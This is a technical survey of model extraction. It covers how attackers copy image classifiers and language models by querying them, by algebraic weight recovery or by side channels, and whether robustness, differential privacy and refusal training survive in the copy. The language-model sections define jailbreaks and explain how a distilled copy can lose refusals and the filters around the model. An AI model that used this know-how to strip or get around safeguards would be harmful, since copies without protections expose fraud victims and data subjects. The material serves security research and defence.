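# Model extraction and the security properties of the copied model: robustness, privacy and safeguards

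## Model extraction and the protections a model can carry

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a working copy of a machine-learning model without its owner's permission, usually by sending the model queries and training a second model on its answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists the names used for the two models. The model under attack is called the target, victim, oracle or mentor, and the imitation is called the substitute, surrogate, clone, student or knockoff. This report uses "original" and "copy" throughout.

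*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives face-scan payment as a case where accuracy alone is not enough. A fraudster who can pass as somebody else by slightly altering an image can spend that person's money. Suppose a company that sells face recognition to shops for such payments trains its model to resist manipulated images and charges for each query. One customer uploads thousands of photographs and trains a model on them and the names that come back. This copy gives nearly the same answers as the original on ordinary photographs, but it may not resist manipulated ones, because the customer has seen only the company's answers and none of the training that made the original resistant.

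### The extraction loop

An attacker chooses inputs, queries the original, records the answers and trains the copy on them, then uses the improved copy to choose better inputs and goes round again. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, worked out an early version for neural networks. Their attacker starts with a handful of inputs, for instance ten images of each handwritten digit, and picks a type of network suited to the task. The original labels the images, and the attacker trains a first, poor copy F. Since the attacker holds the copy's weights, it is easy to compute J_F(x), the derivatives of the copy's class scores with respect to each pixel of an image x. The attacker then moves each image a step of size λ:

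$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big)$$

Here Õ(x) is the class that the original assigned to x, so the step follows the direction in which the copy's score for that class varies. Adding the new images to the old ones roughly doubles the set, and the next round of queries begins. The choice of inputs matters a good deal. When Papernot and colleagues used Gaussian noise to pick the queries, the copies failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble real inputs.

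Some simple models can be extracted without a loop. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted logistic regression models by algebra. Such a model with d input features returns a confidence value of 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), which contains d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 random queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. They trained a digit classifier in their own account on Amazon's service, then extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy matched the original on every input they tested. The method uses soft labels, which give a probability for every class. When a service returned only a hard label, which gives just the top class, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

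The training step is distillation, which means fitting one model to another's outputs. Engineers also distil their own large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run. Adversarial distillation is the same procedure done without the model owner's permission.

### What the attacker wants from the copy

Most early attackers wanted accuracy: a copy that classifies inputs correctly about as often as the original does. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that fidelity often matters just as much. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which copy and original agree, right or wrong. For an original O, a copy Ô and a distribution D of inputs,

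$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\big]$$

Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the original model makes a mistake. If the face recogniser mistakes one twin for the other, an accurate copy should correct the error, while a faithful copy should repeat it. Someone who wants a free product needs accuracy. Fidelity is useful for what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, in which an attacker practises on the copy before attacking the original. Measured fidelity also depends on D, the distribution of inputs used to test it. An attacker who plans to manipulate inputs should measure fidelity on manipulated inputs, because a high score on ordinary photographs does not establish how closely the copy matches the original on manipulated ones.

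The strictest standard for a copy is functional equivalence, which means agreeing with the original on every possible input. Such a copy would be the same function as the original, so it would resist manipulation exactly as well. But Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some networks of depth 2 and width 3k, functionally equivalent extraction takes at least 256^k queries.

In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues proposed robustness extraction as an aim alongside accuracy and fidelity. The copy should perform like the original on both ordinary and manipulated inputs. They also built an algorithm for this, which queries the original with images close to the boundaries between classes.

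### Resistance to manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Papernot and colleagues print a picture that any driver would take for a stop sign and that a neural network classifies as a yield sign. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights, an attacker can compute the change directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes an image x with correct label y and a model with parameters θ, and shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss L:

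$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the image back to within ε of where it began. The operator Π does the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε at 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest value of a colour channel. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, not its gradients, which is one reason to want a copy.

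The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, the trainer carries out the inner maximisation by attacking the current model with PGD, and the outer minimisation by updating the weights on the resulting manipulated images. The trainer repeats both steps for every batch.

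Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified inputs. Robust accuracy is stricter, since an input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines its complement, the robust error, as the probability that f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in the allowed set around x. Because researchers can't try every x′, they run strong attacks instead, commonly an ensemble of four known as AutoAttack. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

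Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 such models, and the most robust reaches 75.28% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Even a perfect copy of that model would therefore fail on about a quarter of attacked images. A perfect score may be the wrong standard, however. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that people also fall short of it, reaching only about 90%, because some permitted changes produce an image that no longer fits its label.

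### Privacy of the training data

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that membership alone can be sensitive. In a medical study of patients with a rare disease, for example, knowing that someone took part comes close to knowing their diagnosis. Training lowers the model's loss on the training records, so in one widely used attack, the attacker computes the loss on the record in question and guesses "member" if it is below the average for training examples.

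Differential privacy puts a limit on every attack of this kind at once. It is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can read it off a finished model. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

One person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. (This ε has nothing to do with the pixel limit above.) *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) puts the same guarantee in terms of an attacker's two error rates. Let P_FA be the rate of false alarms, where the attacker takes an outsider for a member, and P_MD the rate of missed members. Then

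$$e^{\varepsilon} P_{\mathrm{FA}} + P_{\mathrm{MD}} \ge 1 - \delta$$

and the inequality also holds with the two error rates exchanged. Take ε = 1 and δ = 0. An attacker who tolerates false alarms on 5% of outsiders must then miss at least 86% of the members. At ε = 8 the inequalities no longer rule out an attacker who catches nearly all of them, so the phrase "differentially private" tells a buyer very little without the numbers.

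Privacy and robustness can conflict. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), on the extraction of adversarially trained models, cites evidence that robust models are more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones. An attacker who copies a model's robustness could conceivably also copy some of that vulnerability.

### Safeguards of language models

A language model's safeguards are the measures that stop it from helping with misuse. Some are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and rules about who may hold an account. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, define a jailbreak as an input constructed to bypass these mechanisms so that the model disregards its policy constraints. Jailbreaks are related to adversarial examples, but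 the change to the input need not be small, and there is often no single correct answer to compare with.

A safeguard's location affects whether it can carry over to a copy of the model. Refusals are among the model's answers, so they may enter the copier's training data unless the copier never asks the questions that trigger them or deletes them before training. A filter on the company's server is separate from the model, so the copy runs without one unless whoever runs it installs another.

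### The price of a protection and the cost of losing it

Robustness takes a lot of computation and data to train, which makes it tempting to copy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that running a ten-step attack on every training batch makes a training step take about nine times as much computation. Their best CIFAR-10 model, which reached 74% robust accuracy, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in the dataset itself. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel puts the average gap on CIFAR-10 at 7.59 percentage points, comparing robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture.

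Better engineering can reduce these requirements, but robust learning also needs more data for a more fundamental reason. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which two classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions. A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy noticeably better than chance, at a fixed perturbation size, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. The proof shows that a dataset can be large enough for ordinary learning but too small for robust learning, although real photographs do not follow this Gaussian model.

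Yuan et al. and Li et al. both name avoiding these costs as the incentive to steal a model. The incentive is weaker if the thief must run adversarial training on the stolen labels, because the thief saves the cost of labelling, and perhaps some of the data collection, but still pays for the computation.

Model theft harms the owner, but a copy that lacks the original's protections can also harm people who have dealt with neither the owner nor the copier. For example, a shop that buys a copied face recogniser may test it on ordinary photographs and find it as accurate as the original. The first person to discover the weakness may then be someone whose account a fraudster has emptied. Patients whose records were used to train a medical model are in a similar position, because they cannot control who copies the model or what an attacker does with the copy.

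### Transfer, loss and damage to the original

Model extraction raises three separate questions about a protection: whether it transfers to the copy, whether the copy loses it, and whether the copy weakens it in the original. Transfer is a causal claim, so showing it requires comparing the copy with a model that the same person could have trained without querying the original. A copier who uses adversarial training, for example, may produce a robust model whose robustness does not come from the original. Loss is the gap between the original and the copy, which for robustness means comparing their clean and robust accuracy. A copy that keeps half of the original's robustness shows both transfer and loss. The answers also depend on the protection. A differential-privacy guarantee can extend to a copy even if the copier doesn't know about it, provided the copier had no other access to the private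 records.

Testing whether a copy helps an attacker harm the original requires a different experiment, because even a copy with no protections may be useful for this. Papernot and colleagues computed adversarial examples on their copies, whose gradients they could see, and sent them to the originals. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Yuan and colleagues argue that to attack an original that resists manipulation, an attacker needs a copy that has inherited the resistance. If they are right, inheriting this resistance protects the copy's users but also makes the copy more useful for attacking the original.

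## What the attacker can see, and what each kind of access can copy

An attacker who steals the weights file already has the model, while a customer who can only upload photographs and read the returned labels has to rebuild it. How much of a protection either of them gets depends on where the protection is implemented. Adversarial training, differentially private training and refusal training all change the weights. Filters, rate limits, input checks and noise added to answers are implemented outside the model, in software the company runs on its own servers.

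### Stolen weights

A stolen weight file includes protections trained into the weights, but not those that run outside the network. If the face-recognition company used adversarial training, its recogniser is exactly as robust on the thief's computer as on the company's. If the company relied on a program that cleans each photograph before passing it to the recogniser, the thief gets an undefended network. The same applies to privacy. A differential-privacy guarantee on the training procedure covers the weights, so it still holds after the theft. But if the company trained without differential privacy and added noise to each answer instead, the thief can run the network without the noise.

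A copy trained on an image recogniser's answers to queries may keep some protections that a thief who took only the recogniser would leave behind. If a program cleans each photograph before it reaches the recogniser, the copy imitates the two together. If the service adds noise to its answers, any privacy guarantee that comes from the noise extends to the copy, although the guarantee weakens as the number of queries grows. The copy cannot learn a rate limit, because the limit doesn't show in any single answer.

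Some companies ship their models inside cameras, drones and cars, where the customer has the chip but cannot open the model file. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that infers the weights from the chip's power use. They gave the attacker noise-free measurements. The same technique recovers an AES cipher key from fewer than ten measurements. Making a copy as accurate as the original took 5,000 measurements for an eight-layer image classifier and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. The copy is also only approximate, so its robustness may differ from the original's.

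### Recovering the weights through queries

An attacker can work out some networks' weights from their outputs. The method relies on ReLU neurons, each of which adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the network's input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. By looking for these changes in slope, an attacker can find a critical point, an input at which one neuron's sum, including the constant, is exactly zero.

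At a critical point x of a first-layer neuron with weights a, the attacker takes a small step h in some direction Δ, then the same step backwards, and combines the three outputs:

$$\frac{f(x+h\Delta)+f(x-h\Delta)-2f(x)}{h} = g\,|a\cdot\Delta|$$

The rest of the network cancels out because its contributions in the two directions are equal and opposite. Only the switching neuron is left, and g is the strength of its effect on the output. Suppose its weights are 3 and −2. A step along the first input gives 3g and a step along the second gives 2g. A step along both gives g instead of 5g, so the weights have opposite signs. The attacker now knows the weights up to a common scale, which the next layer can absorb, and an overall sign, which takes a separate procedure to find. Once the attacker has solved the first layer, they can compute its outputs and attack the second layer in much the same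 way.

A sufficiently accurate copy has the original's robustness without adversarial training. If the two models' scores never differ by more than e, the models can disagree only where the original's top two scores are within 2e of each other. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, estimated an error bound of about 10⁻⁸ for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used about 8 million queries, without knowing the number or size of the hidden layers beforehand. To find each layer's width, they increased their guess one neuron at a time and checked for patterns in the equations that appear only once the guess is large enough.

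Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced the attack in 2020. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries, but that the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to get the signs and applied it to a network with 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker had already recovered everything else. Foerster and colleagues then showed that recovering everything else failed in practice beyond the third layer.

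Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The equations may not determine every weight deep in a network, and neurons from later layers can be mistaken for neurons in the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The remaining 27% matters for robustness because someone looking for adversarial examples does not pick inputs at random.

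Attacks on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, came later. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recovered all the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and 93.33% of the weights in the next layer. The attack needed the network's raw output scores and about 166 million queries.

When a service returns only hard labels, the attacker cannot measure slopes but can trace the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes from one class to another. This surface is flat except where a neuron switches, where it bends. The attacker can work out a neuron's weights by grouping the bends that belong to it. Carlini and colleagues presented this attack in 2025 and argued that the work it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction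 Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes this because some neurons in deep networks almost never switch off, and finding one of their bends can take exponentially many queries. The paper proposes inferring the missing weights from the next layer, which gives a copy that matches the original as long as those neurons stay on. Random inputs nearly always keep them on, but a deliberately constructed input might not.

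Two results from 2026 show that an attacker who sees only labels can extract part or all of a small neural network with billions of queries. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 with about 2 billion queries in under 13 hours (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026). Ito, Miura and Todo extracted entire networks of about 14,000 parameters, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). The four-layer network took roughly 5 billion queries and the six-layer network roughly 106 billion. At a hundredth of a cent per query, extracting the four-layer network would cost more than $500,000.

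The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of test inputs. Ito and colleagues also compared the weights directly and found them nearly identical. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on predictions does not by itself identify a network's parameters. However, the test inputs were random noise, and the attack did not recover neurons that were active on at most 1% of such noise. Real or manipulated images might activate those neurons, so the copy's robustness would still need to be tested separately.

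These attacks generally assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers as input and that the service computes in high precision, typically 64-bit. A service that accepts only ordinary image files and computes in 16-bit precision meets neither condition.

### Learning from probabilities, labels or text

Attackers usually copy a model the size of ResNet-34, a common image classifier with about 21 million parameters, by training a new model on its answers instead of solving for its weights. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorts these answers into labels, probabilities and explanations. An explanation is typically a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the result.

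Probabilities generally produce better copies than labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collects figures from earlier work. One attack that sent 100,000 unrelated images reached 88.2% accuracy from probabilities and 53.6% from labels. But a different attack with the same number of queries reached 82% fidelity from labels alone, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack.

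A copier could learn robustness from either hard labels or probabilities. A robust recogniser usually names a slightly altered photograph correctly, and the copier can include such photographs among the queries. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary between two names a photograph falls on, while a probability also indicates how close it is to that boundary. A copier with only hard labels would therefore probably need more queries to learn the same boundary.

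Language models answer in text, often without probabilities. If an attacker keeps refusals in the training data for the copy, that data also includes any messages that a filter substitutes for blocked answers, so the copy may learn to imitate some of the filter's effects.

Some services also show the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. When the model refuses, these steps may include its reasons, and training on them could help a copy refuse similar requests that were not in its training data. But a copier who collects reasoning only on mathematics and programming questions will get few refusals.

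### What the attacker brings

Attackers also differ in the data they hold. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues distinguish four levels: images from the same source as the original's training data, images for the same task from elsewhere, unrelated images, and no real images at all. Their first level includes both the training images and new images from the same source. A copy trained on the private records loses the differential-privacy guarantee, but one trained on new records keeps it. An attacker who holds the labelled training set can also run adversarial training without querying the original. At the fourth level, "data-free" attackers generate their own images, though often with a generator that somebody else trained on real ones.

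Knowing the original's architecture may also help the attacker. There are 24 settings, combining four levels of data, three kinds of answer, and whether the copy's architecture matches the original's. A quarter of these settings appear in none of the 47 papers.

An attacker is limited both by the number of queries it can make and by the computation it needs to choose each query and process the answer. A query count alone can leave out most of the work. To recover the second layer of a small network from hard labels, Chen and colleagues needed about 1.8 billion queries and 4.22 hours. They estimate that Carlini and colleagues' method would use as many queries but take nearly 1,500 hours. Attacks designed to copy robustness also need extra computation for each query, because they alter the image before sending it.

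### Which advantages matter

*Attackers Can Do Better* also reports experiments with hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three original models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with 180 combinations of data, architecture, number of queries and method of choosing them. The attacker's choice of images made a large difference. With 45,000 queries to a ResNet-34, a ResNet-18 copy reached 93.4% fidelity using CIFAR-10 images, 89.6% using a more varied collection with the same ten classes, and 77.3% using images from a public generator.

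Matching the target's architecture mattered less. When the target was another ResNet-34, first trained on a larger image collection, a ResNet-18 copy was slightly ahead of a ResNet-34 copy after 1,000 queries and 1.4 percentage points behind after 45,000. Attackers may also need fewer queries than earlier work suggested. Data-free attacks had typically used millions, but this one passed 75% fidelity with 10,000 by choosing the generated images most useful for training the copy. Two earlier label-only attacks reached higher accuracy, about 85% and 88%, but used 8 million queries each.

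The original's accuracy also seems to limit how faithfully it can be copied. The three originals were 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1% accurate, and their best copies with matching architectures reached fidelities of 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8%. These copies reproduced 94.8% to 98.4% of the original's correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. The limit is not strict, since a larger copy of the least accurate original reached 92.0% fidelity, slightly above that original's accuracy. The originals also differed in design and training, which could also explain some of the pattern. The experiments did not include robust models, but if the pattern extends to them, their lower clean accuracy would make them harder to copy faithfully.

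Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed the 47 papers and concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks are comparable, because the attackers start with different knowledge. They recommend comparing attacks only within the same setting and reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity alongside the original model's accuracy. They also recommend relating the number of queries to the difficulty of the task and checking whether the attacker's images overlap with the original's training or test data.

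A third common measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the original. The maximum permitted change to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers, so their transferability scores cannot be compared. None of the three measures shows whether the copy itself resists manipulated inputs.

### Access and protections compared

The table lists what could in principle transfer to the copy. For differential privacy, it assumes that the attacker has no other access to the private records.

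| Access | Robustness | Differential privacy | Trained refusals | Protections around the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weight file | Everything that comes from the weights | Carries over if it covers training; lost if it comes from noise in the answers | Carry over in full | None |
| Weights recovered through queries | Carries over wherever the recovery is accurate | Carries over | Would carry over, but the attacks described here cover only small classifiers | None, though input checks or noise may prevent the recovery |
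| Soft labels | Possible, depending on the queries | Carries over, including any from noise in the answers | Not applicable to image classifiers | Only effects visible in the answers |
| Hard labels | Possible, with less information per query | As for soft labels | Not applicable to image classifiers | Only effects visible in the answers |
| Text answers | Possible if the queries include manipulated prompts | As for soft labels | Possible if the copier triggers and keeps them | Filter messages, but not monitoring or account rules |
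| Text answers with reasoning | As for text answers | As for soft labels | Possible, perhaps with the grounds for refusing | As for text answers |

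## Why a copy that gives the same answers can lack the same protections

Someone who cannot recover a model's weights can copy it by training a new model on a finite set of its answers. Many models fit those answers equally well, and not all of them share the original's robustness. Fidelity, the usual measure of a copy's success, may not reveal this difference because it averages the copy's agreement with the original over ordinary inputs, while robustness depends on the worst input near each of them.

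### Averages and worst cases

Write O(x) and Ô(x) for the classes that the original and the copy assign to an input x, and D for a distribution of ordinary inputs with correct labels y. Fidelity is Pr[Ô(x) = O(x)] for x drawn from D, so it compares the two models only at x itself. The robust accuracy of a model f depends on every input within ε of x:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

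High fidelity does guarantee similar clean accuracy. One model can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree, so their clean accuracies differ by at most 1 − fidelity. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive the same inequality for a set of adversarial examples, but there the disagreement that counts is disagreement on the adversarial examples. For robust accuracy the corresponding bound is

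$$\big|\text{robust accuracy}(O) - \text{robust accuracy}(\hat{O})\big| \le \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat{O}(x+\delta) \ne O(x+\delta) \ \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) defines robust risk as the quantity on the right, with the true labelling in place of the original. Fidelity covers only the case δ = 0. It therefore sets an upper limit on the copy's robust accuracy, which can't exceed its clean accuracy, but no lower limit above zero. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. A copy with 97% fidelity on the same test images must have a clean accuracy between 90.6% and 96.6%, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 96.6%.

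A copy can lose a model's rare behaviour and still agree with it on almost every prompt. If a language model refuses one prompt in a thousand, a copy that never refuses can still match it on 99.9% of prompts.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and every ordinary input has two features, x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y. The original outputs sign(x₁) and the copy outputs sign(x₁ + 20·x₂). On an ordinary input the copy's sum is y + 2y = 3y, so both models are always right and fidelity is 100%.

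Now suppose an attacker can shift each feature of the input (1, 0.1), whose label is +1, by up to 0.3. The attacker can lower x₁ only to 0.7, which is still positive, so the original still classifies the input correctly. Lowering x₂ to −0.2 as well makes the copy's sum 0.7 − 4 = −3.3, so the copy outputs −1. The same attack with the signs reversed works on the other label, so robust accuracy is 100% for the original and 0% for the copy.

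A test with random noise would understate the copy's weakness. If both shifts are drawn uniformly at random between −0.3 and 0.3, the copy still answers correctly 75% of the time.

A single query at (0.7, −0.2) exposes the difference, because the original returns +1 there and the copy returns −1. Among copies of the form sign(x₁ + c·x₂), ordinary inputs rule out only values of c at or below −10, however many are queried, while a robust copy needs c between −1.75 and 3.5. The original's output at (0.7, −0.2) rules out every c of 3.5 or more, and its output at (0.7, 0.4) rules out every c of −1.75 or less, so these two queries leave only robust copies.

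### Which copy training picks

The example proves that a copy can be fragile, but whether a copier would end up with a fragile one depends on the training method. A support vector machine, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, places the boundary as far as it can from the training points. On the raw inputs above, it gives c = 0.1, which is robust. If the copier first rescales the two features to have the same spread, which is a routine step, it gives c = 10 and the attacker succeeds every time, even though fidelity is 100% in both cases.

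Photographs seem to contain many features like x₂, which predict the class well but which an attacker can easily reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. The new labels would look wrong to a person, but a model trained on these images still performed well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the easily reversed features must have been enough on their own to predict the class.

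Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved for a simple distribution that ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on such features. In this distribution, one strong feature equals the label y 95% of the time, and each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, here 0.08, can make the average indicate the wrong label. A support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% accuracy on clean data but under 1% under this attack. One trained to minimise the worst-case loss relies on the strong feature instead and reaches 95% in both cases.

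Tsipras and colleagues trained on true labels and did not study copies, but their distribution can be used to show when a copy's fidelity indicates robustness. Suppose the original is the robust model, which always follows the strong feature and is therefore wrong on 5% of inputs. A copy that relied on the weak features would get those inputs right, so its fidelity would be only about 95%. A copy with 99% fidelity must follow the strong feature on at least four-fifths of the inputs where the two kinds of feature conflict. Shifting the weak features by 2η creates the same kind of conflict, so the 99% copy would withstand that particular attack most of the time.

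In this case the original's mistakes show which features it uses. In the two-feature example, the features never conflict on ordinary inputs, so there are no mistakes to learn from. In practice, copies may not learn much from mistakes either. The copies that Oliynyk and colleagues trained did not reproduce about half or more of their originals' mistakes, although those originals were not robust models.

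### How many queries it takes to check

Anyone who can query both models can estimate fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. By a standard inequality, about 18,500 random inputs are enough, whatever the size of the networks. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether a similar procedure works for robust accuracy. Under that measure, an input counts against a model if the model misclassifies it or gives a different answer at any permitted point nearby. One query is enough to check for a misclassification, but ruling out a different answer nearby requires knowing the model's answer at every permitted point.

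How many queries this takes depends on the model and the shape of the permitted region. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, four extra queries per input are enough if the attacker can move the input anywhere within a diamond around it, because a line that crosses the diamond must cut off at least one corner. The queries at (0.7, −0.2) and (0.7, 0.4) in the two-feature example work for the same reason. If the region is a circle, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver between the points already checked. Ashtiani and colleagues showed that a finite number is enough if a small tolerance is allowed in the circle's radius. But tolerance does not help with a classifier that outputs 1 at a single unknown point and 0 everywhere else.

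A neural network for CIFAR-10 is a much harder case. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the permitted region has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Because the network isn't linear, even checking every corner would not be enough.

A copier also has to compare the copy with the original far enough from each input. Gourdeau and colleagues studied a learner with a very powerful query, which checks whether its model matches the truth everywhere within a distance λ of a training input and, if not, returns a point where they differ. For many classes of functions, if attackers can move inputs further than λ, no amount of training data guarantees robustness under every distribution of inputs. If λ equals the attacker's limit, the researchers could construct learning algorithms that guarantee robustness. These theorems cover the worst case, and robustness may be easier to achieve on real photographs. Still, they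 imply that a copy's agreement with the original within 4/255 of each photograph does not by itself guarantee agreement within 8/255.

### Agreement away from ordinary inputs

Trained networks show the same gap between ordinary inputs and others. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using the original's own training images. When the copies differed from the original only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, they agreed with it on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples computed against the original, and 60.2% of random noise inputs. When the researchers fixed both sources of randomness, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic, agreement on adversarial examples rose only to 73.6%.

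Combining several copies does little to remove this uncertainty. *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* compares five ways of training several copies and pooling their predictions, and reports only marginal gains in fidelity.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, found a similar pattern with about 100,000 hard-label queries to a digit classifier. Their two best copies agreed with the original on 96.1% and 98.4% of test digits, but on only 60.0% and 62.1% of random inputs. Despite these similar figures, one copy was much more useful for attacking the original. The researchers used each copy to alter digits so that the original would mistake them for a chosen wrong digit. This worked for 50.3% of digits with the copy made by an attack that steers its queries towards every class, but for only 11.4% with the copy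 made by the one-step method of Papernot and colleagues.

Researchers who extract decision trees often measure fidelity on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space as well as on test data, as in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025). *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit model explanations, points out that test data can miss branches of a tree that ordinary inputs never reach. Testing on evenly spread inputs is useful for a model with a few features. But evenly spread images look like television static, so agreement on them is weak evidence that the copy and the original will agree on slightly altered photographs.

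### Many near-equal copies

Statisticians call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures of how much such models conflict. For a reference model h₀, a set S of near-equal models and n inputs,

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\big]$$

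$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)\big]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change from switching h₀ to one other model in the set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one model in the set. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each 75% accurate, which is the best a linear classifier can do on those points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because every point gets a different answer from at least one of them. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a model 1% less accurate than the best one reversed its prediction for over 17% of people, and 44% of people had a prediction that changed under at least one such model.

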